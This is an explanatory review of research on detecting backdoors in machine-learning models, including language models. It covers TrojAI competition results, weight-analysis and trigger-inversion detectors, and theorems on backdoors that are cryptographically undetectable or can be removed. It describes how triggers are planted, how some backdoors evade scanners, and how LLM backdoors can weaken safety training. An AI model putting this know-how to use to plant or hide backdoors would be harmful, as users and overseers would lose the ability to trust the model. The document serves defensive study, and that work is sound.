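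The first triggers were coloured polygons on pictures of traffic signs. Some worked only on one class of sign, in one position or in one colour. Other triggers changed the colours of the whole picture, like an Instagram filter. For triggers tied to one class, the test team often also trained the model on correctly labelled pictures of other classes with the trigger added, so the model learned to respond to the trigger only on the intended class.

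### What the scores measure

TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross entropy. If a detector assigns probability $p$ to the correct answer for a model, its penalty for that model is $-\ln p$, and its score is the average penalty. A detector that always outputs 50% scores 0.69. Assigning 90% to the wrong answer gives a penalty of 2.3, and assigning 99.9% gives 6.9. Early detectors were often on the right side of 50% but overconfident, so teams spent a lot of time adjusting the probabilities or capping extreme values. The programme eventually switched to AUC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models.

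A detector that ranks models well may still be of little use to someone with one model to check. If it gave every clean model a score of 0.30 and every backdoored one 0.31, its AUC would be perfect, but that person could not tell whether 0.31 indicated a backdoor without scores from many similar models. In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) found that MNTD, the detector that compares models' answers to chosen queries, had a good AUC but could not reliably classify individual models.

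A fixed threshold doesn't always help either. Neural Cleanse flags a model if one label's mask has an anomaly index above 2. Qiu and colleagues proved that this can never happen in a model with two labels, so Neural Cleanse passes every such model, with or without a backdoor. The median of two mask sizes lies halfway between them, so both are equally far from it, and the index is always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67.

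The study also tested Neural Cleanse on four large architectures and two image datasets, with one clean and one backdoored model for each combination. The triggers were small fixed patches, which Neural Cleanse was designed to find. It classified both models correctly for only one of the eight combinations. It flagged both models for two combinations and passed both for the other five. In total, 9 of its 16 verdicts were correct, while random guessing would average 8. The study still rated Neural Cleanse the most robust of the three detectors it examined, ahead of ABS and MNTD.

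### Results by domain

The final report gives detailed results for two kinds of weight analysis. One trains a classifier on summary statistics of the weights. The other uses a linear classifier on up to 1,000 individual weights, selected because they best separate clean from backdoored models. The table's last column shows the best AUC that the linear classifier's developers list for any other method.

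| TrojAI round | Weight statistics | Linear classifier | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10: object detection | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11: image classification | – | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 12: malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 13: object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14: reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15: question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16: reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
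| 17: malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 18: malware detection | 0.72 | – | – |

The teams wrote up their own methods, so the numbers are less independent than the hidden test sets suggest. A method that succeeds in one round can also fail in the next round of the same domain. The linear classifier scored 0.96 on object detectors in round 10 but 0.52, about the level of guessing, in round 13. A team whose method also failed in round 13 suspected that the triggers were too varied to leave a consistent trace. In round 18, the detector based on weight statistics had a cross entropy of 0.97, worse than always answering "50%", so it must have been confidently wrong about some models.

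Detectors of the same type also differed a lot. In round 11, where the linear classifier reached an AUC of 0.99, another team's weight analysis scored 0.68. It summarised the weights as histograms and ignored the order of the layers, which may have discarded too much information. One detector's AUC is therefore a poor guide to what its whole category can do.

### Weight analysis or trigger inversion?

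Both approaches work on finished models, so TrojAI could compare them on the same test sets. Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger inversion was "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, particularly as the models grew. PICCOLO, a trigger inversion method for text, came first in two of the language rounds and had an AUC of around 0.9 in tests on 3,839 models. In the table above, however, the linear classifier matched or beat every other listed method in three of its six rounds.

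Weight analysis is usually much faster than trigger inversion. In six of the seven rounds for which the report gives running times, the weight statistics took between 9 and 50 minutes for all the models together. The exception was round 13, which took 34 hours because the detector extracted so many features. Trigger inversion runs a separate search for each model. In round 10, backdoor detectors had ten minutes per model, but existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse needed 50 hours on average, because an object detector can have many objects and many possible target classes. K-Arm, a method for image classifiers, repeatedly chooses the most promising label to work on next. It reduced scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two scanners that search for a trigger for every label.

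The two approaches also suit models with different histories. If developers fine-tune many models from the same original, the weights stay close to it, and the changes made by a backdoor are easier to see. Models trained from scratch differ for harmless reasons, including the arbitrary order of their internal units. The linear classifier's developers sorted the weights by size to deal with this. On models from another competition, all trained from scratch, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for a digit classifier and from 0.44 to 0.90 for a traffic-sign classifier. On fine-tuned models from round 11, where the original order was informative, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 for one architecture and from 0.98 to 0.81 for another.

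Weight analysis is harder on large models because a backdoor can consist of tiny changes spread over many weights. In one TrojAI experiment that used the same data and trigger for every model, detection accuracy fell as model size increased. The researchers caution against drawing strong conclusions from this result, because larger models also yield more features, so the detector needs more training examples.

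Trigger inversion can produce a candidate trigger that a person can check, while weight analysis returns only a probability. One of the teams suggests using weight analysis as a quick first screen, then trigger inversion to confirm suspicions. This would save time, but trigger inversion would not be run on any backdoored model that weight analysis had missed.

### Detectors that fit the examples too closely

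A detector overfits when it learns peculiarities of its example models that do not carry over to others. The risk is high in weight analysis because there are far more weights than models. Suppose a detector has 120 example models, half of them backdoored, and examines a million weights that have nothing to do with the backdoor. If the weights vary independently, the best of them will separate the two halves with an AUC of about 0.75 by chance. A detector that selects the weights that best separate the examples would choose that weight, but would do no better than guessing on new models.

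Repeated submissions can overfit a detector to the test set even if the test models stay hidden, because a team can submit a new version every 12 hours and keep whatever raises its score. NIST used the holdout models to check for this. It also ran submissions on the published training models, where a much higher score than on the test set would be a warning sign.

The programme later published fewer example models, to encourage detectors that work more generally. The first round had 1,000 training models, while a language-model round in 2024 had only 12. The smaller set is closer to what a company has when it wants to check one downloaded model, with few or no known backdoored models for comparison. But teams still had to do a lot of work to adapt a method from one domain to another, such as from images to text.

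### Natural trojans

Natural trojans, which are shortcuts that clean models learn in ordinary training, led to many false alarms in TrojAI's second round. The models in that round had not been trained to resist adversarial examples.

The Ex-Ray filter is designed to recognise patterns that only imitate a natural difference between classes. Suppose a scanner has found a pattern that makes a model label pictures of Alex as "Brian". Ex-Ray first looks for the smallest set of internal units that accounts for the difference between the two people. Swapping those units' activations between a picture of Alex and one of Brian should also swap the model's answers. Ex-Ray then looks for the units that account for the difference between pictures of Alex with and without the pattern. If the two sets overlap substantially, the pattern is only imitating a natural difference, perhaps the shape of Brian's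 nose, and Ex-Ray treats it as harmless.

Adding this filter improved accuracy by 17% to 41% for ABS and by 25% for Neural Cleanse. However, an attacker might evade detection by choosing a trigger that resembles a natural difference between two classes.

Whether an alarm about a natural trojan is false depends on what the defender wants to know. A buyer who suspects sabotage would call it false, but an engineer deciding whether the model is safe to use would want to hear about it, because an attacker may still be able to exploit the shortcut. Reese and colleagues see finding flaws that nobody planted as a further use for the detectors.

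### Backdoors that often fail

A low attack success rate makes a backdoor less useful to an attacker but can also make it harder to find. Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern that works on nearly all of its clean images. If the real trigger works on only 30% of them, the search has to find a different and probably larger pattern. PICCOLO avoids part of this problem because its reconstructed words don't need a high attack success rate. After reconstructing them, it tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to the presence of one of them.

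A weak backdoor may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 97%. In language models, a weak backdoor can also help with other attacks. Reese and colleagues cite the BackdoorLLM benchmark, in which backdoors with low success rates still made it considerably easier to bypass a model's safety training.

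At some point, a backdoor works so rarely that it no longer counts as one. In experiments by Abad and colleagues, two of the five attacks hardly worked on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and scanners rarely flagged the resulting models. They consider this reasonable, since there was little to detect. Including such models makes a scanner's detection rate look too low, but testing only backdoors with an attack success rate near 100% doesn't measure how well it detects weaker ones.

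### Language models

In TrojAI's first language-model round, in April 2024, one method achieved a perfect AUC of 1.00. It measured how strongly the beginning of a text determined the rest, assuming that a backdoored model has memorised its trigger and response. But the test set contained only 12 models. If half of them had backdoors, a detector that finds two thirds of backdoored models would have a 9% chance of finding all six.

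The backdoors in that round were also easy to find. Each paired a fixed phrase with a fixed response, and the models were trained on both so often that they readily reproduced them. Given only the word "mercury", for example, one model would complete its trigger, "mercury laboratory thermometer".

The test team therefore designed a less obvious backdoor. The trigger was still a fixed word or phrase, but the model answered the user's question correctly and then advertised an invented product related to the topic. It could write advertisements that were not in its training data. Methods that look for one repeated output, such as BAIT, have much less to find.

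Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem and consider traditional detection methods obsolete for them. Their view is fair for label-by-label search and for triggers that are abstract ideas, but too pessimistic for short fixed triggers, given the results of Microsoft's scanner.

### Where 183 papers concentrate

Like TrojAI, the literature focuses mainly on finished models. Of the 183 papers in the review by Abad and colleagues, nearly 60% propose post-training defences and 33% propose in-training ones. Pre-training defences and those that combine stages make up less than 5%, and less than 1% cover all stages. Model scanners account for only part of the 60%, because the post-training category also includes repairs and checks on live inputs.

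The tests in these papers are often easy. Many leave out adaptive attackers, and only about 5% report how long the defence takes to run. According to the review's introduction, more than 73% of the papers used MNIST or CIFAR-10, both sets of very small pictures. The stronger claim in its conclusion is that 73% tested "only" on these two datasets. About 20% used the much larger ImageNet-1K. The five most common attacks all date from 2021 or earlier, and most are dirty-label.

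### From handwritten digits to ImageNet

To see how much such choices matter, they tested a selection of published defences on three datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet-1K (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes). They used four network architectures, five attacks and poisoning rates of 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, and also ran the defences without poisoning. The 2,798 successful experiments took more than 170 days of computing time.

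The number of defences is 16 in the abstract and 15 elsewhere in the paper, possibly because two of the 16 listed share a row. Only three (Neural Cleanse, Unicorn and BAN) were tested on their ability to detect backdoored models. The other 13 were judged by ASR and clean accuracy after they had been applied, even those that, like Spectral Signatures, begin by flagging suspicious examples.

On MNIST, two defences did consistently well: NAD, which repairs finished models, and PDB, which changes the training. They reduced the ASR to roughly 10% to 18% and kept clean accuracy above 90%. The results on CIFAR-100 were already much more mixed, as these averages over attacks and architectures show:

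| Defence | Stage | ASR at 0.5% poisoning | ASR at 20% poisoning | Clean accuracy without poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metasift | Pre-training | 8.3% | 68.3% | 12.6% |
| Spectral Signatures | In-training | 41.4% | 95.3% | 69.1% |
| PDB | In-training | 34.3% | 20.7% | 71.6% |
| NAD | Post-training | 32.0% | 25.0% | 68.3% |
| Scale-Up | Post-training | 48.6% | 84.3% | 62.4% |
| AIBD | Post-training | 0.0% | 23.1% | 3.6% |

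The test conditions particularly disadvantaged Spectral Signatures, which relies on poisoned examples being a minority of their class. Each class in CIFAR-100 makes up 1% of the dataset, so if an attacker poisons 20% of the dataset and gives all those images the same label, that class contains about 20 poisoned images for every clean one. The method then treats the poisoned images as normal. AIBD has the lowest ASR at 0.5% poisoning, but only because the repaired models classify almost no images correctly.

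On ImageNet, NAD left models with almost no clean accuracy, and PDB did not finish in the time allowed. Metasift was the only defence that worked well, with an attack success rate of at most 1% and a clean accuracy of about 66% to 80%. It is a pre-training defence, the category researchers have studied least. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was poor, however, so its ImageNet results are weak evidence about the category as a whole.

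Abad and colleagues ran all defences with their default settings, which they consider the only fair option, though they admit that this probably underestimates several of them. When they repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times, the ASR varied considerably for more than half of the defences, so small differences between defences may be due to chance.

In the much smaller detection test, the three scanners checked ten poisoned models. They found successful backdoors from BadNets and one other attack, but missed successful ones from Narcissus, a clean-label attack. The paper mentions no clean models in this test, so it gives no false positive rate, and a scanner that flagged every model would have got a perfect score.

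### Dirty-label and clean-label backdoors in language models

Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, found an even sharper divide between the two kinds of poisoning. They tested four defences on backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using news articles, film reviews and a safety dataset. The triggers were rare words, ordinary phrases and sentence styles. These are the average ASRs over the nine combinations of dataset and trigger:

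| Defence | Dirty-label ASR | Clean-label ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 95% |
| BEEAR | 17% | 90% |
| CRoW | 16% | 91% |
| RepGuard | 92% | 31% |
| DeCE | 60% | 63% |

BEEAR and CRoW worked against dirty-label backdoors but hardly at all against clean-label ones, while RepGuard did the reverse. DeCE helped a little with both. Someone who tested BEEAR only on dirty-label attacks would greatly overestimate how well it works.

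To find out why, Zeng and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many simpler features. They compared a clean and a backdoored model, each with and without the trigger, and examined the 60 features that contributed most to each backdoor. Across three triggers in one model and dataset, 91 of the 180 features for dirty-label backdoors were active mainly when the backdoored model received the trigger, compared with 38 for clean-label backdoors. More of the clean-label features also contributed to the model's ordinary processing, which makes them harder to isolate.

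All four defences in this test try to disable the backdoor rather than detect it, so the table does not show how often a detector would flag either kind of model. A model might be easy to recognise as backdoored but difficult to repair. The feature analysis is not a detector either, because it requires the trigger and a clean model for comparison, and a defender normally has neither.

The result is still a reason to test detectors on both clean-label poisoning and poisoning that changes labels. A detector that looks for activity specific to the trigger may have less to find in a clean-label model. The missed Narcissus backdoors also suggest this, though they were in image classifiers. TrojAI's image rounds cannot test it, because the test team planted those backdoors by changing labels.

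### Three meanings of a 90% detection rate

Even with identical attacks, scores from different categories would not be directly comparable, because the detectors judge different things. Suppose that a filter for training data, a scanner for finished models and a check on live requests each catch 90% of what they look for:

| What the detector judges | What it catches | What the attacker has left |
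|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 900 of 1,000 poisoned examples | 100 examples, which may or may not be enough to create a backdoor |
| Finished models | 9 of 10 backdoored models | One model in which the trigger always works |
| Live requests | 90 of 100 triggered requests | A one-in-ten chance with each request, in every backdoored model |

If the third detector's misses are independent, an attacker who sends 20 triggered requests has an 88% chance of getting at least one through. Sending more requests doesn't help against the second detector, because a rejected model never goes into service. Against the first, the attacker's success depends on how many poisoned examples the backdoor needs, which can't be inferred from the detection rate.

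A fairer comparison would start with the same poisoned data, let each defender act on the verdict, and count how many triggered requests still succeed. It would also measure drawbacks such as clean models rejected, harmless requests refused and computing time. Abad and colleagues' ASR figures come close to this for defences that return a repaired model or filter its inputs. They could not calculate an ASR for a scanner like Neural Cleanse in their detection test, because its verdict has no effect until someone decides what to do with the model.

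## What has been proved about detection before and during use?

Tests like TrojAI's measure detectors against particular backdoors. A theorem can cover every detector of a certain kind, including those not yet invented, but only where its assumptions hold. Detection can be impossible because the clean and backdoored cases look identical to the defender, and then more computing power would not help. It can also be impossible in practice because the cases differ but finding the difference would take far too long.

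### Poisoned data and natural features

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* proves that without structural information about the training data, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature. Suppose a dataset contains 100 photographs of aircraft with the same small logo in the corner, all labelled "airliner". An attacker may have added the logo, or the photographs may all come from one airline's press office. The files are identical in both cases, so a program that reads only the files must give the same answer in both and will be wrong in one of them.

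A defender therefore needs an assumption, and the paper examines the ones that existing defences make, often implicitly. It assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data, and uses this to derive a detection algorithm with theoretical guarantees. The guarantees no longer hold if a natural feature is stronger, such as the grass behind the cows in pictures of cattle. Anti-Backdoor Learning makes a similar assumption, that a model learns the trigger faster than anything else.

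Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, reach a similar conclusion by treating detection as a statistical test. They prove that no test can work universally, without any knowledge of the attacker, unless the alphabet (the set of distinct values the data can take) is very small. Small colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels have an alphabet of about 10⁷³⁹⁸ values, so the exception is of little use for images.

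Pichler and colleagues also prove a positive result and stress that detection can still work in specific situations. They argue that every successful detector must rely, explicitly or implicitly, on some information about the attacker. MNTD does so explicitly by learning from examples of known attacks, while Neural Cleanse does so implicitly by assuming that the trigger is small.

### What "undetectable" means

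*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can work out a slight change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantees approval. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

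Let $f$ be a model from the honest training procedure and $f^*$ one from the dishonest company. The backdoor is undetectable if every detector $A$ that runs in polynomial time satisfies

$$\left| \Pr[A(f^*) = 1] - \Pr[A(f) = 1] \right| \le \mathrm{negl}(n),$$

where 1 means "backdoored". The first probability is the detector's true positive rate, and the second is its false positive rate. A detector that catches 30% of the backdoored models will therefore also flag about 30% of the clean ones, which is no better than guessing. The number $n$ sets the level of security, much like the length of a password. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, and $\mathrm{negl}(n)$ stands for a gap that shrinks faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or any other such fraction.

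The definition has a black-box version, for detectors that can only query the model, and a stronger white-box version, for detectors that also have its weights.

### A backdoor that queries cannot find

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can give any model a black-box undetectable backdoor if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography relies on them. The trigger is a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can verify. The model behaves normally on every input without a valid signature, so a detector would have to forge one to find the backdoor.

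Goldwasser and colleagues' signature-based backdoor defeats any scan of the finished model that relies only on queries. It also defeats trigger inversion by someone who has the weights, because these contain only the public key, and making a trigger requires the private key. But Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the part of the model that verifies signatures, so a defender who compares the computational graph with a trusted specification may notice it. A defender who extracts the public key could also use it to check every live request for a valid signature.

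Fine-tuning may not remove such a backdoor. The paper proves that an attacker can convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but does not change under gradient descent, the usual training method. A customer might still become suspicious if fine-tuning had no effect.

### A backdoor that the weights do not reveal

The white-box result applies to a much narrower class of models, those trained with random Fourier features. In this method, a network has one hidden layer whose weights are fixed random numbers, and only the output layer is trained. The attacker follows the training procedure faithfully on the customer's data and tampers only with the random numbers, giving them a hidden pattern.

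Finding the pattern is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. If at least one of two such problems is too hard for quantum computers, no polynomial-time detector can distinguish the backdoored network from a clean one, even with the weights and the training data. The paper outlines a similar result for a one-layer network of the common ReLU units, under a different hardness assumption.

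For these networks, the theorem shows that no fast scan of the finished model can detect the backdoor, whether it uses weight statistics, activations or trigger inversion. Checks on training data fail too, because the data is clean. An auditor who repeated the training would also find nothing wrong if they accepted the trainer's random numbers. The auditor could close this gap by supplying the random numbers or requiring proof that the trainer drew them fairly. Proof-of-Training-Steps would need the same precaution, because its auditor starts from weights the trainer already has.

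This backdoor is easier to expose once someone has used it, because the trigger is the same small change for every input. A bank that obtained one altered application and its original could add the difference between them to other applications. If nearly all the decisions reversed, the model would have a backdoor. The bank still could not use this test to find the altered applications, since adding the difference reverses the decision on those as well.

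### Judging a model and judging an input

Neither of Goldwasser and colleagues' results rules out checking inputs while the model is in use. It can be impossible to tell whether a model has a backdoor ($\mathrm{Det}(\mathcal{F}_\theta)$) even when it is easy to tell whether a given input carries a trigger ($\mathrm{Det}(x^{ts})$).

Suppose a company has a million employee numbers and a model that outputs "yes" for exactly one of them, which the developer picked at random. An attacker, whose employee number is also random, changes the model to output "yes" only for the attacker's number. Inspecting the model reveals one approved number in either case, so no detector can do better than guessing whether the model was changed. But a guard who raises an alarm whenever the model outputs "yes" will always catch the attacker. A randomly chosen employee would have a one-in-a-million chance of setting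 off this alarm, although the rightful holder would set it off every time if the model were unchanged.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study detection on a given input as a game:

1. The attacker, who knows the detector, chooses a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of ordinary inputs and a clean function $f$ from some class $\mathcal{F}$.
2. Chance draws a trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal{D}$.
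3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ on the trigger, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with an ordinary input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with a probability of 50%, and has to say which. The defender can read the whole function and run it on other inputs.

A defender with a working model scanner could also win this game by ignoring the input and rejecting every backdoored function. Judging an input with access to the model is therefore never harder than judging the model alone. However, the game never pairs a backdoored function with an ordinary input, so a defender could refuse every request to a backdoored model without penalty. The detectors that Christiano and colleagues use for their main positive results do not rely on this loophole, because they accept most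 ordinary inputs to any function in the class.

The positive results depend on the assumption that the trigger is random. If attackers could choose the trigger, they could too easily make the backdoored case look like the clean one. Real attackers choose their triggers. The yellow square on a stop sign in *BadNets* is not a random draw from ordinary traffic photographs, so the positive results do not cover attacks like that one.

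### How much a patient defender can achieve

If computing time doesn't matter, the defender's chances depend almost entirely on $\varepsilon$ and the VC dimension $d$ of the class, which measures how flexible its functions are. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible combination of labels. Christiano and colleagues prove that some detector wins with probability at least $1 - 15d\varepsilon$, and that an attacker can limit any detector's probability of winning to at most the larger of 50% and $1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(d-1)\varepsilon$.

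Suppose a class has $d = 10$ and a backdoor changes the function's output on one ordinary input in 10,000. The detector draws 2,000 ordinary inputs, labels them with the suspect function, and learns a new function from them. With a probability of at least 80%, the backdoor affects none of the 2,000 labels. The new function then does not contain the backdoor, and will probably give the answer on the suspicious input that the suspect function would give without the backdoor. The detector repeats this many times with fresh samples and rejects the input if most of the new functions disagree with the suspect one. The theorem guarantees a success rate of at least 98.5%.

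Relearning works better when the backdoor changes fewer inputs. A function from a simple class has to be rather unusual to differ from a normal one at a single point, and relearning removes such irregularities. Neural networks are far more flexible, so with a VC dimension of one million, the guarantee is better than chance only if the backdoor changes fewer than one in 30 million ordinary inputs. This general method also takes exponential time, so it would be impractical for all but tiny problems.

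### What a fast detector can do

A polynomial-time defence exists for any class of functions that a program can learn efficiently, meaning that it can find a good approximation to any function in the class from labelled examples. The detector uses the same majority vote with a faster learning method. It would still need a lot of computation for anything like a modern network, because the proof uses more than 900 votes to keep the error below 1%, and each vote requires learning a new function.

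Defending a decision tree takes much less work. A decision tree reaches its answer by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. Christiano and colleagues show that the defender only has to count the different questions the tree asks about the suspicious input, and reject the input if there are too many.

For a tree with 100 leaves and an error limit of 5%, the alarm goes off when an input needs at least 11 questions. A random input reaches any particular leaf at that depth with a probability of 1 in 2,048, so even if all 100 leaves were that deep, at most 4.9% of inputs would cause false alarms. The trigger is likely to need at least 11 questions. If both the clean and the backdoored tree reached their answer on it within ten, the backdoor would also change the answer for at least one in about a million other inputs. The theorem assumes a backdoor that changes fewer than one in four million,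 so at least one tree must need more than ten questions, and it is probably the backdoored one because the clean tree is unlikely to need that many. The proof requires every combination of answers to be equally common, which is rarely true of real data.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function reaches its answer. They hope such defences will also help against a model that behaves well in training and badly elsewhere even though no attacker planted the behaviour. In that case, nobody draws the trigger at random, and relearning the model might reproduce the problem.

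Circuits are at the other extreme, since they can carry out any computation of a reasonable size. If one-way functions exist and efficient "indistinguishability obfuscation" is possible, no polynomial-time detector for circuits can do noticeably better than a coin toss. Obfuscation rewrites a program to hide how it works without changing what it does. The attacker can use it to hide a change in the circuit's output on a single input, even from a defender who has both the full circuit and the triggered input. A fast model scanner that worked on such circuits could be used as a detector, so the theorem rules out fast scans as well.

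Neural networks can imitate any circuit, so the result extends to an attacker who writes a network's weights directly. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction, though a trained network can be hard to understand for other reasons. They add that a defender with the secret key used to build the circuit could easily detect the trigger. Records of how a model was made may therefore allow checks that are impossible with the finished model alone.

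### Can poisoned data hide a trigger for good?

All these cryptographic backdoors require an attacker who controls more than the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that poisoning cannot achieve the same secrecy when the trigger condition affects training only through the labels of the poisoned examples, as in most dirty-label attacks on language models. If training on those labels teaches the model to recognise triggers, a defender with an equally large labelled sample can run the same training and get an equally good recogniser. A condition that is too hard to learn cannot be planted this way.

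Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. A high number in one secret position triggered the first backdoor. The backdoored models distinguished new triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85% to 93%. The second backdoor's trigger was a condition combining all 16 numbers with secret weights. The models partly memorised their training examples, but on new inputs both they and the defender's reconstructions were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing.

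The theorem is about reconstructing a trigger condition, not discovering that a backdoor exists. It assumes the defender already has many labelled examples, drawn in the same way as the attacker's. An operator might collect these after an attack and use the reconstructed condition to filter later requests, but usually has none before the first attack.

A defender can try to generate examples with trigger inversion. Kaneko did this with PICCOLO for triggers that required several phrases at once. Requiring one or two phrases made inversion no harder, and requiring three to eight made it somewhat harder, but with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The theorem also does not cover poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised using knowledge of the trigger condition, as some clean-label attacks do.

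### How close are the theorems to trained networks?

The theorems cover different combinations of when a defence runs and what it inspects, and most of them describe models that differ from ordinary trained networks.

| Result | Stage and object | Match with trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*: poison looks like natural features | Before or during training; training data | Good, since the argument concerns the data and not the type of model |
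| Pichler and colleagues: no universal detector | Detection in general | Covers realistic data, but not detectors built for particular attacks |
| Goldwasser and colleagues: signature backdoor | After training; model, through queries | Works for any model, but the attacker has to add a component |
| Goldwasser and colleagues: random features | After training; model, with its weights | Poor, since ordinary training changes every layer |
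| Christiano and colleagues: relearning and voting | At inference; live inputs | Poor, since large networks are too flexible and attackers choose their triggers |
| Christiano and colleagues: decision trees | At inference; live inputs | None, since the test counts questions in a tree |
| Christiano and colleagues: circuits | At inference, live inputs; also after training, model | Covers weights that an attacker writes, but probably not weights from ordinary training |
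| Kaneko: no secret triggers through labels | At inference, live inputs, once examples are available | Fairly good for dirty-label poisoning |

None of the results in the table proves that a fast scanner must miss a backdoor when an honest trainer trains a large network on poisoned data. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that poisoning usually leaves detectable traces, and cite Spectral Signatures as a reason. They present the random-features result as a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. Kaneko mentions a construction closer to current language models, in which Draguns and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights. The claim is that a defender cannot elicit the hidden behaviour, which is weaker than claiming that the model looks clean.

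### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If a backdoor is undetectable, the defender can still try to make it harmless. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues propose adding random noise to many copies of each input and averaging the model's answers. For a model whose output lies between −1 and 1, the averaged version $\tilde{f}$ satisfies

$$|\tilde{f}(x) - \tilde{f}(x')| \le \frac{e\sqrt{2}}{\sigma} \lVert x - x' \rVert,$$

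where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. A small change to the input can therefore no longer cause a large change in the output, whatever the attacker did to the model. The drawback is a loss of accuracy. If inputs are spread evenly over some region and the true answer changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, averaging adds no more than $2L\sigma\sqrt{d}$ to the average error, where $d$ is now the number of values in an input.

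These limits are too loose to guarantee much for images. If colour values run from 0 to 1, no two images are more than $\sqrt{d}$ apart. If the true answer is −1 for one image and 1 for another, $L$ must be at least $2/\sqrt{d}$, so the limit on the added error is at least $4\sigma$. To guarantee an added error below 0.1, the defender has to keep $\sigma$ below 0.025. The first formula then rules out a complete reversal only for changes shorter than 0.013, roughly the size of a change to one colour value by three steps out of 255. Averaging may work better in practice, and the defender can measure its effect on accuracy with test data, but an attacker who knows $\sigma$ can choose a larger trigger.

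*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) instead relies on regularities in the correct answers. Its techniques draw on random self-reducibility, which means working out the answer to one question from the answers to random ones. Suppose the correct answer to $x$ is $3x$, with numbers wrapping around to 0 after 100. A backdoored model is right everywhere except at 7, where it outputs 50 instead of 21. To find the answer for 7, the defender picks a random number, say 20, queries the model on 20 and 27, and subtracts the first answer from the second: 81 − 60 = 21. Only two of the 101 possible random numbers, 0 and 7, would lead the defender to query 7 itself. Doing this three times, with a new random number each time, and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of error to about one in a thousand.

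The defender never learns whether the model had a backdoor. The method needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it would also suit a customer who rents a model. Because the conditions concern the correct answers and not the model, an attacker cannot break them with a cleverer backdoor. According to Christiano and colleagues, the paper gives efficient ways to correct individual answers when the truth is almost linear or almost polynomial. For "Fourier-heavy" functions, in which a few regular wave patterns carry much of the information, the defender can produce a whole clean model. Few practical tasks are known to have such a structure; in traffic-sign recognition, for example, adding a random picture to the photograph and subtracting the labels does not give the correct label.

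## How do researchers, standards bodies and defenders use the categories?

Most people who use these categories want to know which defences to test a new attack against, or which checks they can run on the model they have.

### Leaving defences out of a test

Researchers who present a new attack cannot test it against every published defence, so they usually describe an attacker and a defender and leave out defences that this defender could not use. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, sort defences into training, model and testing-time defences. Their attacker trains the model and hands it to a customer, who can check it before or after deploying it. Because this customer has no training data, Nguyen and Tran skip training defences and test only the other two groups.

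Their attack gives each image its own trigger, which breaks the assumption that one trigger works on every input. When images carried a trigger made for a different image, the CIFAR-10 network still classified 88% of them correctly. Neural Cleanse found no suspiciously small mask, and STRIP also failed to detect the backdoored models.

This customer can reasonably skip checks on training data, but skipping them limits what the results can show. Nguyen and Tran write that varying triggers break the basic assumption of "all current defense methods", although they tested none that inspect training data. In their review, they exempt Fine-Pruning and one other repair method from that assumption. Someone who trained a model in-house on data containing such triggers would still not know whether activation clustering could find them.

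The tests also use single methods to represent whole approaches. Of the three model defences that Nguyen and Tran describe as representative, only Neural Cleanse is a detector, while the other two repair models. MNTD, published a year earlier, doesn't look for a small trigger, so the failure of Neural Cleanse is weak evidence of how MNTD would have done.

Park and colleagues, who developed STAR, rule out model-based detection because their attacker puts the backdoor in the prompt and leaves the weights clean. That is a good reason to exclude weight statistics and trigger inversion, because there would be nothing for them to detect. But Park and colleagues also count methods that read activations as model-based, and those could still work when the weights are clean. For example, Xian and colleagues' distance score uses activations to judge a live input, and a prompt that forces strange reasoning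 may well produce unusual activations.

The better reason is that the defender's access is limited. Park and colleagues assume a defender who sees only token probabilities and has no clean examples or clean reference model, so this defender couldn't use the distance score. An operator who runs the model on its own machines could, and would want to know how the score compares with STAR.

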